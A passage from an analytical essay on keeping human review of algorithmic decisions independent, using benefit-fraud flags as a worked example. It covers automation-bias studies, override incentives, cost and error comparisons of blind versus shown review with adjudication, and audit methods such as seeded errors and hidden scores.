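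If that account is right, a doctor could deny 50 claims with a few clicks, but to approve one of them she would presumably have had to take it out of the batch and open the file. Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple tool for sorting routine claims and that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead. As in the UnitedHealth case, the ruling covered what the plaintiffs could argue, not how the doctors had worked.

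### Blame for departing from the machine

Doctors have some reason to worry about disagreeing with an AI system. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had detected the problem.

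In the brain bleed case, about 73% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, compared with 50% when both had missed it and 56% when there was no AI. Similarly, in the lung cancer case, about 79% sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI and 64% against one whose mistake the AI had shared. The radiologist had made the same mistake each time. Jurors were more lenient if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, which is a good reason for an organisation to record and publish its model's error rate.

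*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment, gave 2,000 adults the case of a doctor who received advice from an AI and then harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors more favourably if they had accepted the advice. But when it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. So jurors don't simply punish disagreement, but neither experiment gives doctors much encouragement to disagree.

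Both studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. A benefit reviewer is also more likely to worry about her supervisor than about a jury. But the mechanism may well be similar, since a supervisor looking into a bad outcome also knows how the case ended and can see that the algorithm was right.

A recommendation can also shield people from blame for a decision they would otherwise have been afraid to make. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear for their reputations if someone they release on a recommendation commits a crime.

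### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

A blind first judgement may not solve all this. A reviewer can't deliberately agree with a finding she hasn't seen, but she knows that somebody will compare her answer with the model's, and professional tennis shows that this knowledge can change people's decisions.

Since 2006, players at top tennis tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye's ball-tracking cameras. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' mistakes before and after this change, which was possible because the cameras were already recording matches before challenges were allowed. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. The researchers think umpires paid more attention because they disliked being corrected in public.

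The mix of mistakes also changed. Umpires called more balls in, so they called fewer good balls out but more often let play continue after a ball had landed out. They seem to have shifted towards the less embarrassing mistake. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and having it overturned is probably more embarrassing than having a call corrected that let play go on.

Knowing that a check will follow can make people more careful, which can help when the reviewer judges before seeing the model's conclusion. But the check has to have the same consequences whether she agrees with the model or overrides it, because in a queue of flagged claims she can guess what the model concluded. If a supervisor talks to her only after an override, she can avoid that conversation by writing "stop payments" in her supposedly independent first entry.

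The system for settling disagreements can create the same problem. If the agency sends every disagreement to an adjudicator and no agreements, the reviewer's work is checked only when she disagrees with the model. The adjudicator should therefore also receive a random sample of agreements, without being told which cases they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, an independent reviewer agrees with the model on 830. Sending a tenth of these to the adjudicator would add 83 cases to the 170 disagreements and would catch about two of the 20 false flags the reviewer missed.

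### When a correction takes extra work

The effect of extra work alone is easier to isolate. In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, participants saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly from an AI, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The researchers counted only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

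The participants who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They left more of the AI's errors in place, but they also changed fewer figures that were already correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher before adjustment (68% against 66%), but there was no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

The extra work led people to make fewer corrections, both good and bad, but did not make them worse on average. Whether that matters depends on what the review is for. Suppose the extra work of an override leads the benefit reviewer to drop a fifth of her overrides, including 16 of her 80 correct ones and 18 of her 90 mistaken ones. Her accuracy rises from 89% to 89.2%, but the number of false flags she leaves in place also rises, from 20 to 36.

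The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, but the participants may also have already been trying as hard as they could. They caught 82% of the errors that were simple misprints but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and a bonus couldn't give them that understanding during the task.

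Attitudes to AI mattered more than money. Sceptics let fewer of the AI's errors stand and were more accurate. This evidence does not justify staffing a review with sceptics, because more than half of the AI's figures were wrong, so rejecting one was right more often than not. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. In a queue where 90% of the flags are correct, that habit could cause more errors than it prevents.

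### Whether easier overrides make decisions worse

There is fairly good evidence that people override algorithms badly, so one could object that an agency should want overriding to take some trouble.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose which person in each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their choices had done. Some chose alone, some had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and some had advice from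 a "fair" AI that did not.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They ended up earning no more with the AI than without it. Their overrides partly followed their own preferences about gender and nationality. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, also shifted their choices against women and Italians. The researchers had not tested the AI on a separate group of people, so its advice may have looked better than it would have been for new applicants.

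Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real decisions by American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking recent events.

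This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks more overrides are better, but it doesn't follow that overrides should be hard to make. Friction would help only if it stopped more bad overrides than good ones, and in *Bias in the Loop* it reduced both. There is no obvious reason why a long form should deter careless reviewers more than careful ones. It may do the opposite, since someone who overrides out of prejudice or habit can feel very sure, while a conscientious reviewer is more likely to have doubts and decide not to override.

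The difference between the good judges and the rest suggests that a better filter for overrides is whether the reviewer has information the model lacked. The woman's reviewer has a discharge letter that the model never saw. She is doing what the better judges did if she continues the payments because of the letter, but probably not if she continues them because the woman sounds nice on the phone. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for this kind of guidance on when to override. The agency could give reviewers a list of facts that the model can't take into account and instruct them to look for those facts in every file.

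The objection holds when reviewers have no information beyond what the model uses and a fair test shows that their overrides make decisions worse. The agency then has no good reason to ask them to review these cases. It would do better to improve the model or stop using it, as Green argues, or to admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards that the law then requires. If it keeps the review but quietly discourages overrides, it spends time and money on a human check that brings few benefits.

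### Why rewarding overrides would fail too

An agency worried about rubber-stamping might be tempted to praise or pay reviewers for overrides. In the earlier calculation, a reward *r* for each override reduces its cost, so the reviewer overrides when

*p* > (*w* + *x* − *r*) ÷ (*x* + *y*)

If an override takes no extra work, either mistake brings blame of 10, and every override earns a reward of 8, the reviewer gains by overriding any flag she thinks has more than a 10% chance of being false. When one flag in ten is false, the average flag is already at about that threshold before she opens the file, so she would need almost no evidence to let a fraudulent claim continue.

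A minimum override rate has the same flaw. Suppose the agency expects reviewers to override at least 5% of flags, and the model improves until only 3% are false. Out of 1,000 flags, 30 would be false, so a reviewer who made the expected 50 overrides would wrongly override at least 20 correct flags.

Paying only for overrides that later prove correct is less harmful, but it still gives the reviewer a reason to override when in doubt, because she earns nothing for rightly confirming a flag. The agency would have to reward correct confirmations as well as correct overrides. Even then, money may have little effect. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* made no difference, although in maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on a wrong AI when a correct answer earned them more.

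### The remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to make agreeing and overriding take the same work. The form for the first judgement does this by asking for a short reason whatever the verdict. Asking for no reasons would take less time, but an adjudicator would then have nothing to compare. If each reason takes two minutes, requiring one for all 1,000 verdicts instead of only the 170 overrides adds about 28 hours of staff time.

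Either verdict should also leave the reviewer with the same amount of work. For example, stopping the payments might trigger an automatic letter, while continuing them might mean ringing the hospital and updating three records. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that one group should judge whether the AI was right and another should make the corrections. The agency could do the same by passing the calls and record-keeping to a colleague. This would add a second queue and some delay, and the colleague would have to understand a file that somebody else has read.

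Instead of approving each override, supervisors can check a random sample of all verdicts. They will see fewer bad overrides before those take effect, but that seems tolerable for flagged claims if disagreements already go to an adjudicator, who can stop a bad override without the reviewer needing her supervisor's permission.

Managers should stop scoring staff by how often they agree with the model and, where possible, score them by how often they are right. Sometimes the right answer emerges without extra work, for example when an appeal uncovers new evidence, but that happens mostly in cases where the agency stopped the payments. For the rest, experienced staff have to investigate a random sample of cases, including ones where the reviewer and the model agreed. This is expensive, and a small sample is weak evidence about any one person. If the agency investigates 50 of a reviewer's 1,000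 cases, only about five will be false flags, and whether she caught three or four of them is mostly luck. The results are therefore more useful for judging the team and the procedure than for deciding individual pay rises. Reviewers should still see them, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

Reviewers' time is likely to be the largest expense. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, which it notes depends on the judgement they have to make. An agency can find out how much they need by timing a few people who read files properly without seeing the model's answer. If they need ten minutes per file, 1,000 files take about 167 hours, while the 40-second confirmations took about 11. The agency should then set reviewers' workload in hours and let the number of finished cases vary.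 If it can't pay for those hours, it can send fewer flags to review and leave the remaining payments running, which will let some fraud through. Cutting the time per file instead would in effect restore the quota.

None of this helps if reviewers expect punishment. According to the EDPS, they can exercise real control only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding. Implicit consequences are harder to prevent, because a manager can give somebody the dull cases or a lukewarm reference without mentioning overrides. A written rule helps a little. It could state that nobody will be penalised for a verdict given in good faith with a reason that refers to the file, and that the agency is responsible for mistakes, whether the reviewer agreed with the model or overrode it. Poland's experience suggests that the rule has to protect local managers as well, or they will pass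 the pressure on to reviewers.

Protecting reviewers who override the model makes it harder to deal with one who is careless or who continues payments for people she likes. The agency needs to be able to act against her, but a few overrides that turned out badly are poor grounds for doing so, since every reviewer will have some. It should check a random sample of her decisions, including flags she confirmed, and judge her confirmations and overrides by the same standard.

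## Comparing the designs by cost, delay and errors

Blind first judgements, adjudicators and fair workloads all take staff time, so an agency needs to know how many errors that time prevents. An invented example makes the designs easier to compare, but its results depend on how well people catch a model's mistakes.

### A month of 10,000 flags

Suppose the benefit agency's model flags 10,000 claims a month, 1,000 of them wrongly. A reviewer who judges the files on her own misses 20% of the false flags. She also wrongly clears 10% of the true ones, which lets improper claims continue.

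In a *shown review*, the reviewer sees the model's finding from the start. She accepts 70% of the flags without examining them and judges the rest as well as she would have alone. This takes an average of two minutes per file, compared with six for a blind review. An adjudicator resolves 90% of disagreements correctly, spending ten minutes on each.

| Design | False flags upheld | True flags cleared | Total errors | Staff hours |
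|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Shown review | 760 | 270 | 1,030 | 333 |
| Blind review | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Shown review with adjudication | 784 | 27 | 811 | 418 |
| Blind review with adjudication | 280 | 90 | 370 | 1,283 |
| Blind review for a random tenth and shown review for the rest, both with adjudication | 734 | 33 | 767 | 505 |

In the blind review, the reviewer wrongly upholds 200 of the 1,000 false flags (20%) and wrongly clears 900 of the 9,000 true ones (10%). Reading all 10,000 files at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours.

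In the shown review, the reviewer lets 700 false flags through without examining them. She also misses 60 of the 300 false flags she does examine, so 760 get through in total. She wrongly clears 270 of the 2,700 true flags she examines. The 10,000 files take 333 hours at two minutes each.

The adjudicator sees only the overrides. The shown review produces 240 correct overrides and 270 mistaken ones, which take 85 hours to settle. The adjudicator wrongly reverses 24 of the correct overrides and lets 27 of the mistaken ones stand. The blind review produces 800 correct overrides and 900 mistaken ones, which take 283 hours. The adjudicator wrongly reverses 80 of the correct ones and lets 90 of the mistaken ones stand. The last row combines a tenth of the blind figures with nine-tenths of the shown ones.

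Without an adjudicator, both kinds of review make more errors than the model does alone, because true flags outnumber false ones by nine to one. For every 100 flags, wrongly clearing a tenth of the 90 true ones adds nine errors, while catching four-fifths of the 10 false ones removes eight.

The shown review behaves like a blind review of 3,000 files, with the model deciding the other 7,000. Its error count therefore always falls between those of the model and the blind review. The reviewer spends 300 of the 333 review hours reading 3,000 files at six minutes each, and the other 33 clicking "confirm" on files she hasn't read. If the agency spent the same 418 hours on blind review with adjudication for about a third of the flags and let the model decide the rest, it would make about 795 errors instead of 811.

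This comparison underrates a reviewer who knows which files to open. If the 30% she examined contained 60% of the false flags, shown review with adjudication would leave 592 errors. The comparison also ignores anchoring, and that omission favours shown review. If the score led her to miss half of the false flags she examined, and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 811 to 892.

### When one error is worse than the other

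Adding the two kinds of error treats them as equally bad. An honest claimant who loses her housing support may lose her home, whereas the agency loses money when a reviewer clears a correct flag. The sums can be large. According to the ICO, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

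The table counts the less serious error as 1 and the more serious one as 5.

| Design | Both errors equally bad | Upholding a false flag is five times as bad | Clearing a true flag is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Shown review | 1,030 | 4,070 | 2,110 |
| Blind review | 1,100 | 1,900 | 4,700 |
| Shown review with adjudication | 811 | 3,947 | 919 |
| Blind review with adjudication | 370 | 1,490 | 730 |
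| Random tenth blind, both with adjudication | 767 | 3,701 | 900 |

Blind review with adjudication does best in all three columns. The model alone would do better only if clearing a true flag were more than eight times as bad as upholding a false one. If upholding a false flag were more than about ten times as bad as clearing a true one, the agency would do better to drop the adjudicator and let the reviewer's decision stand, because the adjudicator sides with the model against 80 honest claimants whom the reviewer would have cleared.

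The weights matter much more if the agency can't afford adjudication, because it then can't tell whether review helps without deciding how bad each kind of error is. Without adjudication, the reviewer clears 800 false flags but also 900 true ones, so her work is worth having only if upholding a false flag is at least 1.125 times as bad as clearing a true one.

### Where blinding stops paying

How much blinding helps also depends on the reviewer's skill. Let *m* be the share of false flags she misses and *c* the share of true flags she wrongly clears when she judges alone. With the other figures unchanged and an adjudicator in place, switching from shown to blind review avoids

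630 × (1 − *m* − *c*)

errors a month. The gain falls to zero when *m* and *c* add up to 1. A reviewer at that point clears true flags exactly as often as false ones, so her verdicts have nothing to do with the facts.

| False flags missed | True flags wrongly cleared | Errors avoided by blinding | Extra hours | Hours per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 536 | 824 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 441 | 865 | 2.0 |
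| 50% | 20% | 189 | 935 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 40% | 63 | 1,145 | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1,250 | No gain |

Blinding therefore reduces errors with any reviewer who does better than chance. But blinding a poor reviewer prevents fewer errors and creates more work for the adjudicator, so each avoided error takes many more hours.

With the original reviewer, blinding protects 504 more honest claimants a month and lets 63 more improper claims continue. If staff time costs £30 an hour and each improper claim costs £1,000, the agency pays about £180 for every honest claimant it protects, which seems a low price for preventing someone from wrongly losing her rent money.

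Without an adjudicator, the reviewer has much less room for error. If she misses 20% of the false flags, blind review makes fewer mistakes than shown review only when she wrongly clears less than 8.9% of the true ones. If she wrongly clears 10%, blind review makes slightly more mistakes.

Blind review with adjudication beats the model alone as long as the adjudicator settles more than about 53% of disagreements correctly. The riskier assumption is that the adjudicator's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. If the adjudicator agreed with half of the reviewer's mistaken overrides, adjudication would leave 730 errors instead of 370 after blind review, and 919 instead of 811 after shown review.

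The gap between two minutes and six is also open to question, because it comes from reading files that would otherwise go unread. Hiding the score adds little time by itself. The veterinary radiologists who judged first took about as long as those who saw the AI's output from the start. If an agency's reviewers already read every file with the score on the screen, hiding it may add almost no time.

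### Whether people and models do better together

All these figures assume that the reviewer can catch a useful share of the model's mistakes, but adding a person to a model often doesn't help. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) in which most studies showed no *complementarity*, meaning that the person and the model together did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

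The paper's theorem gives one reason why complementarity is hard to guarantee. It concerns two parties whose probability estimates are accurate on average, and a fixed rule that turns their estimates into a decision. If the rule must never do worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases look like, it has to follow the same party almost every time. The proof allows an arrangement in which one party only identifies the other's obvious errors, such as the one the hospital discharge letter exposes in the earlier benefit case. The theorem also makes very few assumptions about the cases, and combining judgements often works when more is known about how the two parties' errors are related.

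The best evidence about professionals comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without a model's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five specialists.

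The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer when they had the predictions. The clinical history, which the model was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and these effects partly offset each other in the average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes in combining the evidence. The radiologists gave the model's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also treated the prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. A benefit reviewer makes the second mistake if she counts the meter readings and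 the score based on them as two pieces of evidence.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case for one condition, allowing $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the model alone should decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the model's prediction. The model dates from 2019 and the radiologists had only brief training with it, so the exact proportions may not apply to newer tools. But the finding fits a review in which the person judges separately and brings information the model lacks.

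Moehring suggested two remedies in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Organisations could train people to weigh a model's estimates properly, or developers could train models to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. A model trained this second way might be less accurate on its own but more useful to a reviewer.

### Letting the model take the easy cases

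If people mostly help on cases where the model is unsure, an organisation could send them only those. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They measured how often people were right at each level of confidence the model expressed, and used the results to predict which designs would work best. They then tested the designs on about 2,000 new participants, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The model was GPT-4o without internet access.

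| Design | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People shown the model's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Model alone | 73.3% | None |
| Model decides when confident, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Model decides when confident, people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

When people judged every statement, showing them the model's estimate clearly helped, though they still did slightly worse than the model alone. The benefit of seeing the estimate is a reason against blind review when the reviewer is weaker than the model and the reviewer's verdict is final. When the model decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them its estimates made no significant difference. Dividing the cases this way provided nearly all the benefit of using both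 people and the model.

These participants erred differently from the radiologists. They gave the model reasonable weight but trusted their own judgement too much. Twenty-nine percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the model would have raised it by only 0.1.

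A benefit agency should be careful about copying this design. It works when a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues ensured this by checking the estimates against known answers, but a benefit agency rarely learns the true answer. Its model may also be most confident when it lacks a decisive fact, as when it gave 87 out of 100 to a woman who was in hospital. An agency that divides the work this way should therefore also have people review any file with a hospital record or another fact the model can't take into account, along with a random sample of the rest.

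The experiment also left out a blind judgement followed by adjudication, the design that did best in the invented example. The researchers estimated that a computer combining people's answers with the model's in the best possible way would reach 75.3%, so there was little left to gain from the information the people and the model already had. An adjudicator who phones the hospital can do better because she obtains new information.

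### When a person makes the result worse

People can also lower a model's accuracy. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at a technical university to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students read short profiles and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose almost identical estimates for the two sources.

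Students who could adjust the estimates made them less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. A reviewer who behaved like this would spend her time correcting small errors and let large ones through.

The students had no special knowledge of the people in the profiles, and the adjusted estimate was final, so the result is mainly a warning for agencies whose reviewers have only the information given to the model.

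Better models make it even harder for a person to add anything. In an August 2026 version of their fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that summer, replaced GPT-4o. With internet access, it classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. If people judged every statement while seeing its estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would send people 13.9% of the statements but raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the model alone.

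This is a projection that combines the new model's answers with the behaviour of people who took part in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key.

The invented agency would see a similar decline. If only 3% of its flags were false instead of 10%, blind review with adjudication would still remove errors, but removing each one would take about ten hours of staff time instead of two. Below about 1.4%, even this design would create more errors than it removed, and it could be worthwhile only if the agency considered upholding a false flag worse than overturning a correct one. An agency should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it installs a new model.

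### Delay and staff resistance

If the agency doesn't hire staff to work the extra hours, cases will take longer. A team with 1,000 hours a month would need less than half that time for shown review with adjudication. With blind review and adjudication, it would finish about 7,800 of the 10,000 cases each month, and the backlog would grow by 2,200 a month. After six months, a new case would wait about seven weeks. Hiring two more full-time staff would prevent the backlog.

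Adjudication also adds a second wait in about 5% of cases after a shown review and 17% after a blind one. If payments continue during the wait, the agency bears most of the cost of the delay, because nine-tenths of the flagged claims are improper. If payments stop when a claim is flagged, honest claimants go without money they are owed, and the slower design may hurt them more than its accuracy helps.

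There is little direct evidence on whether staff resist blind review, apart from the low ratings that the veterinary radiologists gave the AI after judging first. Adjudication may cause more resentment because it takes away the reviewer's final say, which people seem to value. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 66% of students chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human source when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. Letting students adjust the estimate raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, although their adjustments reduced accuracy.

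Reviewers' approval of a tool is also poor evidence that it works. Only 13% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment thought the model was unlikely to help in clinical practice, though it hadn't improved their average performance. An agency should still take complaints about workload seriously, because they may show that six minutes is too short.

### A rule for choosing a design

An agency can choose between the designs by working through four questions in order.

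1. **Can the reviewer tell false flags from true ones?** The agency should have her judge a sample of cases blind and then investigate those cases properly. If she clears false flags hardly more often than true ones, no order of work will rescue the review. The agency should give her information the model lacks or stop asking her to review. Automating the decision openly instead may be unpopular. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.
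2. **How much harm does an error do?** If a typical error costs more than the staff time needed to avoid it, about two hours in the invented example, the agency should use blind review with adjudication. If one error is more than about ten times as bad as the other, it should let the reviewer's verdict stand whenever that verdict avoids the worse error.
3. **Can the agency undo the action?** A platform that wrongly hides a holiday photo can restore it within the hour, so a shown review and a good appeal process may be enough. A family that has been evicted can't easily get its home back, so the blind review has to come before the action. Emergencies are the exception, and there the blind review should follow the action immediately.
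4. **Are there enough hours for the volume?** If not, the agency should review fewer files rather than shorten the six minutes, starting with those that contain facts the model can't take into account and those where the model is unsure. If it has to keep a shown review for most cases, it should still send a random tenth through blind review. That costs the invented agency 87 extra hours a month and avoids only 44 errors, but it also shows what reviewers conclude when they haven't seen the score.

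## Testing whether the review is independent

An auditor can compare the verdicts from a random sample of blind reviews with those reviewers reach when they can see the model's score. The auditor can also plant wrong findings in the queue, give two reviewers opposite findings about the same case, and check whether the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes. All four tests have weaknesses, so it is worth running more than one.

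### Hiding the finding in random cases

The software picks some of each reviewer's cases at random and hides the finding in them. It still computes and stores the finding, so the auditor can later count how often the verdict matched it. The *framing effect* is

agreement in shown cases − agreement in blind cases

Suppose reviewers agree with the model in 485 of 500 shown cases (97%) and 425 of 500 blind ones (85%). The framing effect is 12 percentage points. If *s* and *b* are the two agreement rates and each group has *n* cases, the 95% interval is

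(*s* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √[(*s*(1 − *s*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) ÷ *n*]

or about 8.5 to 15.5 points here. The finding therefore seems to have added about 60 agreements in the 500 shown cases. The formula treats the cases as unrelated, so the real uncertainty is larger if a handful of reviewers judged them all.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on a working judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk tool recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit at bail hearings. The researchers chose at random which cases came with the recommendation. The judge's decision matched it in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it and 75.5% of the 948 where the judge did, so seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 points (interval about 1.7 to 9.5). It did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

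An average can hide opposite effects in different groups. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. An auditor should therefore also calculate the framing effect separately for different groups of claimants.

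The Dane County researchers also had to deal with missing outcomes, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it. But random assignment makes the share of people who would have behaved well about the same in both groups, so this unknown cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. A benefit agency could use the same method if it later investigated the claims it had kept paying.

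Few field tests like this exist. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) used an AI tool to help find 274 randomised trials comparing people's decisions with and without an algorithm. Only 68 took place in real settings, and 52 randomised individual decisions. Just 51 tested whether the algorithm's effect changed as people got used to it.

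The main weakness of hiding scores case by case is that it can change the reviewer's behaviour. A reviewer who sees the score in only half of her cases may develop only half the habit of following it. Suppose that seeing every score would eventually add 10 points to her agreement with the scores through habit. In Wang and Baiocchi's simple model of growing automation bias, a test that hid half of the scores would detect about 5 of those points, and one that hid a tenth would detect about 9. Hiding only a tenth is therefore more realistic, but the agency then needs 5,000 cases to get 500 blind ones.

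Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead. Some always see the finding, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it on staggered dates. The auditor can then separate reviewers' first reaction to the tool from the habit they develop, and check whether their judgement is worse after the tool is removed. But the design needs many reviewers. In one simulation with a moderate habit effect, it gave a better estimate of the overall effect only with more than about 830 decision-makers. Most agencies will therefore have to randomise cases and accept some underestimate of the effect.

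The test can also miss framing that reaches both groups. If the queue contains only flagged cases, both groups know that each case was flagged, so the test measures the effect of the score and the rationale but not of the flag itself. An agency that already hides every finding should use closed cases for the half in which reviewers see the finding. Otherwise, it would give some real claimants a review it believes is worse.

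### Planting wrong findings

A framing effect doesn't reveal whether reviewers catch errors. Seeded cases do. The auditor takes files whose correct answer an appeal or investigation has already established, changes the names and dates, attaches a wrong finding and adds the files to the queue a few at a time. The catch rate is

wrong findings overridden ÷ wrong findings planted

If reviewers catch 21 of 60 planted errors, the rate is 35%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 24% to 48%. The Wilson interval works better than the simpler formula in small samples. Even at the top of that range, reviewers would let more than half of the planted errors stand. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases.

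A low catch rate could mean that the finding misled the reviewers or that the files were hard. To distinguish the two, the auditor can give the same files to other reviewers without any finding. If they judge 80% correctly and the catch rate was 35%, the finding probably accounts for the 45-point difference. The auditor also needs to plant some correct findings, because a reviewer who overrides everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

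Whoever writes the seeded cases will inflate the catch rate if they make the errors too obvious or invent files that reviewers learn to recognise. It is safer to copy the model's real mistakes, such as the claim of the woman who was in hospital. Airport threat projection systems show screeners at once whether they caught the fake, which helps with training. For measurement, the auditor should give feedback only after the whole batch is finished, because earlier feedback would change how reviewers treat the remaining cases.

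### Giving two reviewers opposite findings

Here the auditor makes two copies of a closed case. They are identical except that the model recommends stopping the payments in one and continuing them in the other. Two reviewers, assigned at random, each judge one copy without consulting the other. The pull of the finding is

(pairs where both follow their finding − pairs where both go against it) ÷ all pairs

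Suppose that in 100 pairs, both reviewers follow their findings 30 times, both go against them 4 times, and they reach the same verdict 66 times. The pull is 30 minus 4, or 26 points, with an interval of about 16 to 36. The auditor subtracts the 4 because two people sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to the finding, and those disagreements should fall equally often in either direction.

The difficulty of the files can't explain this result, because both reviewers had the same evidence. The experiment that showed raised COMPAS scores to one group of laypeople and lowered scores to another used the same principle. A weakness of this test is that one of the findings may look absurd. A reviewer who sees the model recommend continued payments for a flat with no electricity use may realise that she is in a test. At least one finding in every pair is also wrong, so reviewers see far more errors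 than they would in ordinary work.

The test involves deliberately misleading staff about somebody's case, so it needs strict safeguards:

- The auditor uses only closed cases, with names and other identifying details removed.
- Reviewers work in a copy of the software that can't change payments, send letters or write to a claimant's record.
- Somebody outside the review team approves the plan.
- Staff know in advance that audits sometimes include altered findings, and learn afterwards which ones they saw.
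- Managers don't use the results to discipline individuals.
- If the test suggests that the original decision was wrong, the agency reopens the real case.

The first two also apply to seeded cases taken from real files, except that these cases can go through the live queue if the software blocks every action that would normally follow the verdict.

### Looking for shared errors

If reviewers defer to the model, they will tend to be wrong when it is wrong. To check this, a panel of experienced staff judges a random sample of finished cases afresh. Suppose it finds the following in 400 cases:

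| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 324 | 36 |
| Model wrong | 16 | 24 |

If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the expected number of shared errors would be

model's errors × reviewer's errors ÷ cases

or 40 × 60 ÷ 400 = 6. The panel found 24, four times as many.

Deference is only one explanation for shared errors, because some cases are hard for both the model and the reviewer. Suppose that 100 of the 400 cases are hard, and that the model gets 30 of these wrong and the reviewer 40. In the other 300, the model makes 10 errors and the reviewer 20. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, they will share about 12 errors in the hard cases and fewer than one in the easy ones, so difficulty alone would produce about 13 shared errors.

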